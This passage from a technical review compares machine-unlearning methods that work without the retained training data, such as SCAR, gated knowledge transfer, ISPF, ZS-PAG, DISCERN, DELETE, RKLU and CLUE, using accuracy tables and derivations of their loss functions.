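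Bonato and colleagues also tested distillation outside unlearning. They took a ResNet-18 they had already trained on CIFAR-100 and trained it further on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, using only the distillation loss. After the first five epochs, its test accuracy held steady at about 76%. They conclude that the loss can preserve a model's knowledge when the training data is gone. In this run, at least, training on surrogate images did little harm by itself. The result doesn't show that the student learned CIFAR-100 from ImageNet, because the network could already classify CIFAR-100 images at the start and would have scored about 77% with no further training. The rows for random-sample removal are better evidence that distillation protects accuracy, because there the forgetting loss pushes the weights away from their old values.

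### Which surrogate images work for SCAR

Bonato and colleagues compared five surrogate sets in class removal. COCO contains photographs of everyday scenes, and the condensed set contains artificial images that summarise ImageNet.

| Surrogate set | Number of images | Retain accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Retain accuracy, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10,000 | 72.9% | 63.0% |
| COCO | 10,000 | 71.6% | 62.0% |
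| Condensed ImageNet | 10,000 | 72.1% | 62.4% |
| Random public photographs | 2,000 | 72.2% | 60.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 10,000 | 16.6% | 17.1% |

The first four sets give nearly the same accuracy. The largest gap between them on CIFAR-100 is 1.3 points, less than the standard deviation of about 2 points over ten runs. The 2,000 random photographs do as well as 10,000 images from ImageNet. COCO also works in random-sample removal, where Bonato and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 72.5% on CIFAR-100, against 73.2% with ImageNet. An engineer whose model classifies ordinary photographs therefore doesn't need to search long for a surrogate set.

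Noise fails badly as a surrogate. Bonato and colleagues conclude that surrogate images must contain patterns that activate the network's filters, and work on training new students supports this. Asano and Saeed found that a student trained on crops of a noise image reached 19.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 66.1% for crops of a photograph of animals. *Neighbourhood Distillation* (2020) also reports that Gaussian noise can't teach a whole deep network, though it can teach small, shallow parts of one.

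But a lack of useful patterns can't fully explain SCAR's result, because noise was much worse than no surrogate images at all. On CIFAR-100, the student kept 66.9% accuracy with the forgetting loss alone, but only 16.6% when noise was added. If noise merely carried no information, accuracy should have stayed near 66.9%, so training on noise must have done damage.

Haroush, Hubara and colleagues (2019), in *The Knowledge Within*, describe a likely reason why training on noise reduces accuracy. Many networks, including ResNet-18, contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale features using a running mean and standard deviation. These values normally update during training, so if the network trains on noise, they shift to match the noise, and the network then rescales the features of real photographs wrongly. Haroush and colleagues recommend keeping the original values fixed, which they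 found reduces the problem somewhat.

If SCAR's student updated its running values in the usual way, some of the collapse comes from these layers and not from the missing patterns. Repeating the noise test with fixed values would separate the two causes. The test could also be run on a vision transformer, a type of network that uses a different kind of normalisation (Yavuz, Sarıyıldız and Larlus, 2026, *IDeaL*). SCAR already works on one with ImageNet surrogates. In class removal on CIFAR-100, the transformer's retain accuracy fell from 85.5% to 82.0%.

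### Are the images really out of distribution?

The title of the SCAR paper calls the surrogates "Out-Of-Distribution Images". Bonato and colleagues checked this description with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which they used to measure how far apart the distributions of pixel values in two image collections are. For every surrogate set, the probability that such a difference would arise by chance was below 0.001. They consider this especially important for TinyImageNet and the ImageNet surrogates, where they wanted to rule out leakage between the datasets.

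The test can't rule that out. It compares how often each pixel value occurs, not what the pictures show, so a slightly brightened copy of CIFAR-100 would count as a different distribution from CIFAR-100. And with millions of pixels, even a trivial difference produces a tiny probability.

The overlap is almost certain for TinyImageNet, which Frank and Davis note is a direct subset of ImageNet. It has 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a random draw of 10,000 ImageNet photographs should include about 2,000 from those classes. Some may be photographs the model trained on, at a different size. If all 100,000 of TinyImageNet's training images come from the 1.28 million in ImageNet, the draw would contain about 780 of them. In random-sample removal, a tenth of the training images are in the forget set, so about 78 of those 780 would be images that SCAR is supposed to forget, and the distillation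 loss would train the student to reproduce the teacher's answers on them.

The COCO result is only partly reassuring. COCO contains no deliberate copy of TinyImageNet or CIFAR-100, but it includes bicycles, buses, bears and elephants, which are all CIFAR-100 classes. The random photographs probably show some familiar objects too. On TinyImageNet, ImageNet surrogates did 1.0 point better than COCO and 2.3 points better than the random photographs. Shared classes may explain some of this lead, but the lead is small enough to be chance.

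Better evidence comes from experiments that removed the shared classes. Frank and Davis's new CIFAR-100 student, trained on ImageNet without those classes, still came within two points of one trained on the original images. In a similar check on CIFAR-10, Nayak and colleagues combined pictures of house numbers with photographs from either TinyImageNet, which may share classes with CIFAR-10, or the 90 CIFAR-100 classes that do not overlap with it. The student scored 79.2% when the photographs came from TinyImageNet and 79.1% when they came from CIFAR-100. It scored 75.9% with house numbers and celebrity faces.

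Shared classes may matter more for TinyImageNet. When Frank and Davis trained new students from a TinyImageNet teacher, the students reached 59.4% accuracy with ImageNet images that excluded the shared classes, compared with 67.1% with TinyImageNet's own images. They did not test ImageNet with the shared classes included, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from excluding them. Unlearning with SCAR on CIFAR-100 probably doesn't depend on shared classes, but its TinyImageNet results with ImageNet surrogates are not a test of out-of-distribution images.

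### Fields with no obvious surrogate

Bonato and colleagues tested SCAR only on images of everyday objects, such as those in CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, for which similar photographs are plentiful online. They acknowledge that the need for a surrogate set could limit SCAR in other fields.

Distillation on unrelated images has done worst where the classes differ only in small details. Fang and colleagues tried to teach new students to tell bird species apart using photographs of scenes such as rooms and landscapes. The students reached 11.1% accuracy, while the teacher scored 49.4%. For dog breeds, the figures were 10.2% and 56.7%. The right surrogate set can help a good deal. Frank and Davis trained a student to recognise aircraft models using ImageNet photographs with the aircraft removed, and it reached 83.9% accuracy, compared with 89.6% when trained on the original images. Training on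 food photographs gave 70.5%, and CIFAR-10 gave only 11.4%.

Unrelated images can work even when the task has an unusual subject. In the same experiments, a student trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs scored 98.6% at classifying satellite images of land, the same as when trained on the original satellite images. Types of land differ in broad colours and textures, which many photographs contain.

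Medical images may be closer to the birds than to the satellite images, because a diagnosis can depend on a few faint spots. There is little direct evidence. *Classification of Diabetic Retinopathy Using Unlabeled Data and Knowledge Distillation* (2020) used unlabelled random images to teach a student to grade an eye disease, but then trained the student further on labelled examples, which a retain-free method doesn't have. In *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation*, Popp, Laube and colleagues (2025) warn that when distillation data covers too little, the student may rely on misleading shortcuts. A hospital without labelled scans couldn't easily detect this.

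A hospital could use public scans of the same kind as surrogates or, if none exist, generate images by computer. Yavuz and colleagues compared several kinds of artificial image for teaching vision transformers. "Dead Leaves" images, which consist of randomly overlapping shapes, worked best, but not as well as real photographs. The researchers then used the teachers to improve the artificial images, a step towards letting a model generate its own substitute data.

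An engineer can also compare candidate surrogates before unlearning, without labels or training data, by counting how often the original model assigns them to each class. Frank and Davis score the balance, with 1 meaning that the teacher uses every class equally often. For the CIFAR-100 teacher, the best surrogate set scored 0.98 and the worst photographs 0.63. But the score only roughly predicts the student's accuracy. For the aircraft teacher, abstract graphics scored 0.85 and the best photographs 0.81, yet the photographs produced a student that was almost fifteen points more accurate.

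## Can the model generate its own substitute data?

An engineer who can't find suitable surrogate images can try to use the original model to generate some. The model's weights determine which patterns raise each class's score, so a program can start from random pixels and adjust them until the model assigns them to a chosen class with high confidence. Chundawat and colleagues based their two class-removal methods on this idea in 2022.

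### Noise made to order

The simpler method extends UNSIR, an earlier technique that damages a network's knowledge of a class by training it on specially made noise, then repairs the network with real images from the retain set. Chundawat and colleagues replaced the real images with more noise. For each retained class i, they start from random pixels N and adjust them to minimise

L(M(N), i)

where M is the original model and L is its classification loss for the label i. After up to 400 steps, the model classifies the pixels as class i with little error, so they call the result error-minimising noise. For the forgotten class they do the reverse and maximise the loss. They then train the model on both kinds of noise for a few steps, two in the case of CIFAR-10.

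This worked badly. On CIFAR-10, retain accuracy fell from 84.1% to 20.5% in AllCNN, a small convolutional network. (The paper doesn't specify whether accuracy was measured on training or test images, but the original 84.1% suggests test images.) On MNIST's handwritten digits, it fell from 97.8% to 10.6%, no better than guessing among the nine remaining digits. With LeNet, an older and smaller network, retain accuracy on MNIST stayed at 97.0%, but the network still correctly classified 99.4% of the images of the digit it was supposed to forget.

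Chundawat and colleagues blame the quality of the noise. An image can have a low loss without resembling the training data, because a network confidently gives the same label to many different patterns, including meaningless ones. The original model also classifies this noise almost perfectly from the start, so training has little error to correct until the forgetting steps have already done damage.

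### Gated knowledge transfer

Their better method, gated knowledge transfer (GKT), trains a new student from random weights instead of editing the original model, which serves as the teacher. A third network, the generator, turns lists of random numbers into images. Each round of training adjusts the generator once to increase the KL divergence between teacher and student on its images, then adjusts the student ten times to reduce it. A second term in the student's loss trains its intermediate layers to respond like the teacher's. Once the student matches the teacher on one kind of image, that kind produces little divergence, so training pushes the generator towards other kinds.

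Data-free distillation of this kind already existed, but Chundawat and colleagues added a filter, called the gate, between the generator and the student. It discards every image for which the teacher's probability for the forgotten class is 0.01 or higher. The student should therefore learn the teacher's behaviour everywhere except on the forgotten class.

On CIFAR-10 with AllCNN, GKT reduced forget accuracy to 0% and kept retain accuracy at 82.0%, two points below the original. Retain accuracy fell much further with other networks. With ResNet9, a shorter relative of ResNet-18, it dropped from 84.8% to 56.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 82.8% to 39.4% on SVHN, a dataset of house number photos.

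Even the good results depend on information that a company without data wouldn't have. Forget accuracy can rise later in training because the images that pass the filter still carry a little information about the forgotten class. On MNIST with AllCNN, it rose sharply after about 250 epochs. Chundawat and colleagues therefore report the version of the student with the highest retain accuracy among those with zero forget accuracy. They needed labelled images of both the retained and the forgotten classes to choose this version.

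### How the filter starves the student

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient Data-Free Unlearning*, explain why GKT loses accuracy. The generator's training rewards disagreement between teacher and student, and the student never learns the forgotten class. If the teacher gives an image a 90% probability of belonging to that class and the student gives it 0.1%, the class contributes 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.001), or about 6.1, to the KL divergence. A retained class to which the teacher gives 90% and the student 60% contributes only 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.36. Training therefore pushes the generator towards images of the forgotten class, which the filter discards.

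Zhang and colleagues measured this on SVHN with the digit 7 as the forgotten class. The share of generated images that were 7s rose from 10% in ordinary distillation, which has no filter, to 45% with the filter. The filter discarded these and another 33% that were other digits but that the teacher scored as slightly like a 7, leaving only 22% of the images to train the student. On CIFAR-10 with AllCNN, the filter discarded 146 images per batch at the start, 235 after 12 epochs and 225 after 50.

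Chundawat and colleagues had already noticed that most of the generated images would eventually belong to the forgotten class, but they treated this mainly as a reason to stop training before that happened. In one of their tests, with the threshold set to 0.1, no image passed the filter after about 1,750 epochs, and the student stopped learning.

When Zhang and colleagues ran GKT on CIFAR-10 with AllCNN, its retain accuracy was 57.6%, far below the 82.0% in the original paper. The original figure is for one forgotten class, while the rerun averages over all ten, and Zhang and colleagues mostly used a different data-free distillation method as the basis. The original paper's favourable choice of student may also explain some of the gap. The lower figure is consistent with the original paper's own results for ResNet9.

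### Two repairs

Zhang and colleagues' method, Inhibited Synthetic PostFilter (ISPF), changes both the generator's loss and the way the student uses its images. With T for the teacher's probabilities and S for the student's, the generator now minimises

L_IS = −Σ T_k log(T_k/S_k) + Σ T_f log(T_f/S_f)

The first sum covers the retained classes k and the second covers the forgotten classes f. In GKT both sums have a minus sign. Zhang and colleagues' inhibited synthesis changes the second to a plus, so disagreement about the forgotten class raises the generator's loss. For the image in the earlier example, the forgotten-class term now adds 6.1 to the loss instead of subtracting it. On CIFAR-10 with AllCNN, inhibited synthesis reduced the number of discarded images after 50 epochs from 225 to 51.

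The other change, PostFilter, removes the need to discard any images. It edits the teacher's raw scores, or logits, before the student copies them. Let t be the list of scores for one image, K the number of classes and F the number of forgotten ones:

Δ = Σ (t_f − min(t)), summed over the forgotten classes

new score = t_k + Δ/(K − F) for a retained class, and min(t) for a forgotten class

For example, suppose there are four classes, the first is the forgotten one, and the teacher's scores are (4, 1, 0, −1). PostFilter lowers the forgotten class's score from 4 to the lowest score, −1, and splits the difference, Δ = 5, equally among the three retained classes. The new scores are (−1, 2.67, 1.67, 0.67). The teacher's probabilities change from 93.0%, 4.6%, 1.7% and 0.6% to 1.7%, 65.4%, 24.1% and 8.9%. GKT would have discarded this image, but with PostFilter the student can use it to learn how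 the teacher ranks the other three classes.

A simpler edit would set the forgotten class's probability to zero and rescale the rest. In the example, that gives 0%, 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, which is almost the same target as PostFilter's. PostFilter adds an equal amount to every retained score, which keeps the ratios between their probabilities unchanged, as rescaling does. The two edits therefore differ only in the small probability PostFilter leaves for the forgotten class. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report that PostFilter is better at both keeping accuracy and forgetting.

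The table gives retain accuracy on test images. Forget accuracy was 0% for the retrained model and for every unlearning method in the table. "Plain distillation" trains a new student on generated images without any attempt at unlearning.

| Model | CIFAR-10, AllCNN | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, one class removed | CIFAR-100, ten classes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.9% | 92.0% | 70.3% | 70.3% |
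| Retrained | 91.4% | 92.4% | 70.4% | 70.1% |
| Plain distillation | 84.9% | 83.3% | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| GKT | 57.6% | 58.1% | 59.7% | 49.9% |
| Inhibited synthesis only | 84.9% | 80.5% | 60.7% | 58.3% |
| PostFilter only | 76.8% | 81.2% | 61.7% | 57.1% |
| ISPF (both) | 86.0% | 83.3% | 62.1% | 62.6% |

ISPF does at least as well as plain distillation in every column, so forgetting no longer reduces accuracy. The remaining loss of five to nine points comes from training a new network on generated images. Better filters can't recover those points, but starting from a copy of the original model, as SCAR does, largely avoids the loss.

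In the CIFAR-100 results, GKT's loss of retain accuracy also depends on which classes are removed. The ten removed classes in the last column come from ten of CIFAR-100's 20 broad categories, so each has related classes among the retained ones, and the filter also discards images of those related classes. When Zhang and colleagues instead removed all ten classes of two categories, GKT's retain accuracy was 56.0%.

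GKT and ISPF, like SCAR's self-forget variant, can't remove random samples. Blocking the images that the teacher classifies as the forgotten class isn't enough even for class removal, because the student still learns the class from the other images.

### Sampling instead of training a generator

Later methods try to avoid training a student from scratch. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Source-free Unlearning via Energy-Guided Data Synthesis and Discrimination-Aware Multitask Optimization*, cite the computational cost of distillation as their reason. Their method, DSDA, draws synthetic images with Langevin dynamics. This technique needs an energy function E, which is low for images that resemble the training data and high for others. In its standard form, each step is

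x ← x − (η/2)∇E(x) + √η ξ

where x is the current image, η is the step size and ξ is fresh random noise. The gradient term moves the image towards lower energy. The noise keeps different runs from all ending at the same few images, which matters because surrogate images need variety. Error-minimising noise has no such term and simply moves towards a low loss. Wang and colleagues speed up the sampling with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, and with Runge-Kutta methods, which estimate the path more accurately.

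DSDA then updates the model with several objectives at once. A step that helps the model forget can reduce its accuracy on the retained classes, so DSDA adjusts the gradients to reduce such conflicts. It also refines how the features of the retained data are distributed. Wang and colleagues report that DSDA outperforms existing unlearning methods on three benchmark datasets.

Lee et al. (2025) again use a generator in *RUAGO*, but they make its images gradually more complex as unlearning proceeds. They also align the images with the original training distribution by inverting the model, or working back from its outputs to likely inputs. They report results comparable to or better than those of methods with access to the retain set.

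### Stand-ins made from the forget set

If the engineer still has the forget set, its images can be used to generate substitute data. *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation* presents ZS-PAG, a method that turns each forget image into an adversarial image by changing its pixels slightly so that the classifier assigns it to a different class. The target is the class that the original model ranks highest after the true one, because reaching it usually takes the smallest change. The network then processes the image more like an example of the target class, though a person may still see the forgotten one.

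ZS-PAG does not train the model to classify these stand-ins. Instead, it uses them to find out which changes to the weights would affect the retained classes. It runs the stand-ins through the original model, records the inputs to each layer, and uses singular value decomposition to find a set of perpendicular directions S that span them. Each forgetting step then loses its component along those directions:

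w ← w − η(I − SSᵀ)∇ℓ

Here w is a layer's weights, η is the step size and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the forgetting loss. To see why this protects the retained classes, suppose a layer's output is the weighted sum w·x, and every input from a retained class has the form (a, b, 0). A forgetting step of (0.3, −0.2, 0.5) would change the outputs for these inputs. The projection leaves only (0, 0, 0.5), which doesn't change them because the third component of each input is zero. The output for a forget image whose third component is 2 still shifts by 1.

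An experiment on SVHN with a VGG-type network supports this explanation. Training on random wrong labels lowered retain accuracy from 95.5% to 80.4%. With the projection, retain accuracy was 95.0% and forget accuracy was 1.5%. Projecting away random directions instead lowered retain accuracy to 59.1%, so the stand-ins carry useful information about the retained classes.

ZS-PAG also selects which wrong labels to give the forget images. It uses influence functions, which estimate how training on one example changes the loss on others, to find labels that should lower the loss on the stand-ins. A penalty keeps these labels away from the true ones. Choosing labels this way raised retain accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.8 to 3.3 points. The table shows test-image results for the complete method and for the paper's own run of GKT. FaceScrub is a set of celebrity faces.

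| Dataset and network | Original, retain | Retrained, retain | GKT, retain | ZS-PAG, retain | ZS-PAG, forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, ResNet | 96.2% | 96.3% | 73.1% | 96.5% | 1.9% |
| SVHN, VGG | 95.5% | 95.6% | 94.3% | 95.6% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 83.8% | 86.6% | 74.7% | 85.5% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 73.3% | 75.4% | 63.5% | 75.5% | 2.0% |

Retain accuracy rises slightly above the original in every row, which the researchers attribute to the choice of labels. Some of the rise would probably occur anyway, because the model can no longer misclassify an image of a retained class as the removed one. The retrained models also improve.

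These are the best results of any image-generating method here, although ZS-PAG has an advantage over GKT and ISPF because it has access to real images. It is also fairly fast, taking eight and a half minutes on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, compared with 82 minutes for retraining.

The stand-ins cover the retained classes unevenly. The researchers found 100 per class sufficient, but each forget image supplies only one, which represents the retained class it most resembles. Even forgetting ten CIFAR-100 classes yields only 5,000 stand-ins, an average of about 56 for each of the 90 retained classes. Classes that look nothing like the forgotten ones may get none. The good results on CIFAR-100 suggest this does little harm, perhaps because forgetting mainly damages similar classes, as Cheng and colleagues found in their experiment with aquarium fish.

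The paper's stated goal is to remove specific samples, but its experiments remove only whole classes. The projection would be hard to adapt to random samples because it protects every class except the one to be forgotten. If the forget images came from all the classes, it would have to protect all of them. The features of the forget images would then lie mostly along protected directions, and the projection would cancel most of the forgetting.

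### Generating feature vectors instead of images

A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, while its feature vector in ResNet-18 has 512, so feature vectors should be easier to imitate than images. Synthetic vectors can also go straight into the network's final layer. The crudest way to make them is to draw random vectors and label them with the model, which *DISCERN* credits to Dehghani Tafti and colleagues.

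Before any deletion request arrives, DISCERN runs the training images through the network and fits a probability distribution to each class's feature vectors. Engineers can then delete the images. When a request comes, DISCERN preserves accuracy on the retained classes by drawing 1,000 synthetic vectors from their distributions and training the final layer to label them correctly. At the same time, it runs the real forget images through the whole network and applies a forgetting loss. SCAR uses similar statistics, but for forgetting.

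The fitting procedure chooses among five families of distributions. The bell-shaped Gaussian describes a cloud around a centre, as do the Laplace and Student's t distributions, which allow more outliers. The other two families describe directions, and suit classes whose vectors have about the same length and point roughly the same way. The researchers found this pattern in both vision transformers they tested, and DISCERN used a directional distribution for every class in them. For the convolutional networks, it mostly chose Gaussians on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a mixture on CIFAR-100. The researchers ruled out a more flexible model that places a small Gaussian on every training vector, because anyone who held it could reconstruct the vectors.

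DISCERN has two forgetting losses. The margin loss reaches zero only when the correct class's score is at least 10 below the highest other score. The confidence penalty instead makes the probabilities of the retained classes as even as possible on the forget images.

With the margin loss, removing one CIFAR-100 class from ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, lowered retain accuracy on test images only from 85.0% to 84.7%, with forget accuracy near zero. ResNet-18 lost much more, going from 79.4% to 70.5%. Averaged over all the networks and datasets, removing a class took 69 seconds, compared with 92 minutes for retraining. (Retraining here started from a network already trained on ImageNet, as the original models did.)

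DISCERN is mainly meant to delete classes one after another, as requests come in. The researchers removed the same 20 CIFAR-100 classes either all at once or in 20 separate steps. The table gives DISCERN's test accuracy, with the confidence penalty on the two transformers and the margin loss on the two convolutional networks. The last column is for a much simpler method, which trains the model on the forget images with random wrong labels and saves no statistics.

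| Network | Original, retain | All at once, retain | In 20 steps, retain | In 20 steps, forget | Random labels in 20 steps, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 85.0% | 85.8% | 78.3% | 18.2% | 65.2% |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 85.9% | 80.4% | 75.1% | 0.1% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 79.5% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 2.7% | 35.4% |
| EfficientNetV2-S (convolutional) | 84.8% | 75.0% | 41.8% | 5.4% | 48.7% |

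Deleting classes in steps is much harder than deleting them all at once. DELETE, a method that uses only the forget set, kept 84.8% retain accuracy on ViT-B/16 when it deleted all 20 classes together, but 2.5% when it deleted them one at a time. DISCERN kept far more retain accuracy on both transformers. On ViT-B/16, however, the model began to recognize some of the removed classes again, and accuracy on the classes removed so far rose from 2.7% after five deletions to 18.2% after twenty.

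To test whether the choice of distribution matters, the researchers also ran DISCERN with a Gaussian for every class. With the confidence penalty, choosing the distribution improved the results in 31 of 40 sequences of deletions. Averaged over the steps, retain accuracy was about four points higher and forget accuracy about nine points lower. With the same loss, the Gaussian was better for removing a single class, so choosing the distribution is worthwhile only for repeated deletions.

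On the convolutional networks, DISCERN did worse than random labels, even though it had statistics from the training data. Accuracy was still low with the confidence penalty, at 26.9% for ResNet-18 and 1.0%, which is chance level, for EfficientNetV2-S.

DISCERN protects only the final layer, which is likely a weakness. Unlearning also changes the last stage of the backbone, but the synthetic vectors enter the network after that stage, so only the forgetting loss acts on that stage. With each deletion, the backbone's vectors for real images can drift further from the saved distributions, which describe the original model. Surrogate images avoid this problem because they pass through the whole network.

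## Can a model keep its accuracy using only the data to be forgotten?

An engineer with no surrogate images and no saved statistics may still have the forget set. The original model's predictions on these images contain some information about the retained classes, because it gives those classes small probabilities. For example, if a network has to forget cats, it might label one cat photograph 90% cat, 6% dog and 4% fox. Unlearning has to remove the 90% for cat, but the dog and fox probabilities depend partly on weights that the network also uses to recognise real dogs and foxes. If the student no longer predicts cat but keeps dog and fox in the same 6 to 4 ratio, those weights may change little.

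*Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, CVPR 2025) builds a method called DELETE on this idea. The teacher is a frozen copy of the original model. For each forget image, DELETE sets the teacher's probability for the forgotten class to zero and rescales the others to add up to 1. The cat photograph's probabilities of (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) become (0, 0.6, 0.4), and the student trains to match this target. In code, this only requires setting the forgotten class's raw score to minus infinity before applying the softmax. ISPF uses almost the same target, but DELETE applies it to real forget images and its student starts as a copy of the teacher.

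### Splitting the unlearning loss

Zhou and colleagues derive the target by splitting the KL divergence in two. Let p be the target and q the student's probabilities, with u the forgotten class. Write p_rest for the total probability of the retained classes, and p̂ for their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. Since each retained class has pᵢ = p_rest × p̂ᵢ, the logarithms separate and

KL(p‖q) = KL([p_u, p_rest] ‖ [q_u, q_rest]) + p_rest × KL(p̂‖q̂)

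The first term, the forgetting loss, depends only on the probability assigned to the forgotten class. The second, the retention loss, depends on how the remaining probability is distributed among the retained classes. DELETE's target has p_u = 0 and p_rest = 1.

Before training, the student's output for the cat photograph is still (0.90, 0.06, 0.04). The forgetting loss is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.30, and the retention loss is zero because the student already splits the remaining probability 60 to 40 between dog and fox. Suppose the output after some steps is (0.10, 0.80, 0.10). The forgetting loss has dropped to 0.11, but the retention loss has risen to 0.28, so further training mostly moves the dog and fox probabilities back towards a 60 to 40 split.

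Training on random wrong labels fits the same formula. If the random label is fox, the target is (0, 0, 1) and the loss starts at 3.22, with 2.30 from forgetting and 0.92 from retention. Zhou and colleagues describe such methods as leaving the other classes without supervision. The effect is arguably worse, because training can reduce the 0.92 only by moving dog's share to fox, which erases the ranking.

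Gradient ascent has no retention term. It lowers ln q_u, which has no minimum, so training has no natural end. For a single image, the gradient on the forgotten class's raw score is q_u with DELETE and 1 − q_u with gradient ascent. As q_u drops from 0.90 to 0.01, the gradient falls from 0.90 to 0.01 with DELETE but rises from 0.10 to 0.99 with gradient ascent. Gradient ascent therefore makes its largest changes for images that the network has already stopped recognising.

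The small probabilities that DELETE rescales to form its target might be mostly noise. Networks are often almost certain about their own training images, and an output of (0.9999, 0.00006, 0.00004) gives the same target of (0, 0.6, 0.4), with the small probabilities multiplied by ten thousand.

Zhou and colleagues' experiments suggest that the differences among the target's probabilities for the retained classes help preserve accuracy. They evened out these probabilities by raising the teacher's temperature. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on test images of the retained classes was 95.0% at the normal temperature of 1, but 76.9% at 5, 30.4% at 10 and 18.8% at 15. Forget accuracy was zero at all four temperatures. When they instead left the forgotten class half of its original probability, forget accuracy rose to 76.8% and retain accuracy stayed at 95.3%. Forgetting therefore depends largely on the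 probability left to the forgotten class, and retain accuracy on how the rest is divided among the other classes.

### DELETE's results

The table gives accuracy on test images after removing one class from ResNet-18.

| Method | Retain set? | CIFAR-10, retain | CIFAR-10, forget | CIFAR-100, retain | CIFAR-100, forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 95.3% | 97.0% | 77.8% | 67.0% |
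| Retrained model | yes | 95.2% | 0% | 77.6% | 0% |
| DELETE | no | 95.0% | 0% | 76.6% | 0% |
| Random labels | no | 82.2% | 1.6% | 67.0% | 1.0% |
| Gradient ascent | no | 75.5% | 7.2% | 70.7% | 0% |
| Bad Teacher | no | 87.1% | 18.8% | 71.4% | 3.0% |
| Bad Teacher | yes | 95.0% | 0.3% | 77.6% | 0% |
| SCRUB | yes | 94.9% | 0% | 77.4% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning | yes | 93.8% | 0% | 74.2% | 0% |

Fine-tuning trains the model further on the retain set. Bad Teacher and SCRUB are distillation methods that normally copy the original model's outputs on retained images. Without those images, Bad Teacher loses about six more points on CIFAR-100. DELETE uses no retained images, but on CIFAR-100 it beats fine-tuning and comes within about a point of the two distillation methods.

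DELETE did similarly well on three other networks, two of them transformers, with CIFAR-10 accuracy within one percentage point of retraining. On TinyImageNet it kept 62.2% accuracy, compared with 64.4% for retraining and 60.3% for the next best method that used only the forget set. The advantage over cruder methods can be small on easy tasks. When one person was removed from a network that recognised ten, accuracy on the others was 97.7% with DELETE and 97.2% with random labels.

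Zhou and colleagues also froze the final layer to test whether changing the backbone alone could produce forgetting. On CIFAR-10, DELETE still reduced accuracy on the data to be forgotten to 0% and kept 95.4% accuracy on the other classes. This doesn't establish where the forgetting happens when the final layer can also change.

For every method that trains the network, the researchers searched for the best learning rate between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻², but they don't report which images they used to compare the rates. A company without retained images could not repeat such a search. The search may matter less for DELETE, which worked well at the same learning rate however many classes they removed.

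A student can have zero forget accuracy and still produce outputs that differ from a retrained model's. *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* (2025) notes that earlier evaluations measured only the forgotten class's score.

### RKLU: equal shares for the other classes

*RKLU* (Kumar, Nadimi and Gogineni, presented at the ESANN conference in April 2026) uses the same kind of loss with a different target. It adds an equal share of the forgotten class's probability to each of the other classes. For the cat photograph, dog and fox each gain 0.45, so the target is (0, 0.51, 0.49). Dog still ranks above fox, but the ratio of their probabilities drops from 1.5 to 1.04.

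This target is nearly uniform when the network is confident and there are many classes. If one of TinyImageNet's 200 classes has a probability of 99.99%, the target gives every other class about 0.5%. Zhou and colleagues' temperature experiment suggests that such a target should do harm, but Kumar and colleagues didn't compare RKLU with DELETE, and their own results are respectable. Removing one TinyImageNet class from ResNet-18 with RKLU lowered retain accuracy from 70.2% to 66.5%, while gradient ascent lowered it to 12.9%. On a vision transformer, RKLU lowered retain accuracy from 85.3% to 84.1%. Forget accuracy after RKLU was zero on both networks.

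The ResNet-18 result slightly exceeds the retrained model's 66.3%, but that is a weak standard. Leaving out one of 200 classes should hardly affect accuracy on the others, so the retrained model's four-point loss probably comes from training for only ten epochs.

RKLU also works on text. On newsgroup messages sorted by topic, removing one topic from the language model DistilBERT lowered its accuracy on the others from 70.8% to 69.8%. Accuracy fell by four points for the larger RoBERTa.

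### CLUE: making forget images look unfamiliar

DELETE and RKLU edit the teacher's output, but in *CLUE* (WACV 2026), Sayyed, Bastian and colleagues edit its input. They reason that once a network has unlearned cats, a cat photograph should be out of distribution for it, like a picture from any class it never learned. They add strong random noise to each forget image, run the noisy version through the teacher, and train the student to match the teacher's probabilities when given the clean version.

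A second loss term comes from energy, a common measure for detecting out-of-distribution images:

E = −T log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ/T)

Here the zᵢ are the raw scores. Unfamiliar images usually have low scores and therefore high energy, so CLUE lowers the sum of exponentials on the forget images. Lowering the sum isn't enough, because it can leave the model's predictions unchanged. At T = 1, for example, scores of (5, 2, 0) give a sum of about 157. Subtracting 5 from each score reduces the sum to about 1.06 but doesn't change the probabilities or the predicted class. The distillation loss specifies the new probabilities.

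CLUE also updates only the 1% of weights most important to the forget set, estimating each weight's importance by multiplying the weight by its gradient. This restriction protects accuracy more than either the distillation loss or the energy loss does. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, the complete method kept 89.7% retain accuracy on test images, close to the retrained model's 90.2%. Without the restriction, it kept 51.3%. Removing only the distillation loss left 88.4%, and removing only the energy loss left 88.7%.

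The same small network still recognised 10.5% of the forget set. ViT-Base, a vision transformer, did better on CIFAR-10, with 95.9% retain accuracy against 96.9% for retraining and only 2.0% forget accuracy. With more classes, the cost rises:

| Dataset and network | Retrained, retain | CLUE, retain | CLUE, forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ViT-Base | 85.7% | 80.8% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 62.9% | 54.8% | 3.8% |
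| VGGFace2 (480 people), ViT-Large | 89.4% | 76.3% | 3.2% |

Sayyed and colleagues rank methods by their average gap from a retrained model across four metrics. Two of these are forget accuracy and the result of a membership inference attack. In the paper's tables, one rises by almost as much as the other falls, so the average counts forgetting twice and is less informative than the separate accuracies.

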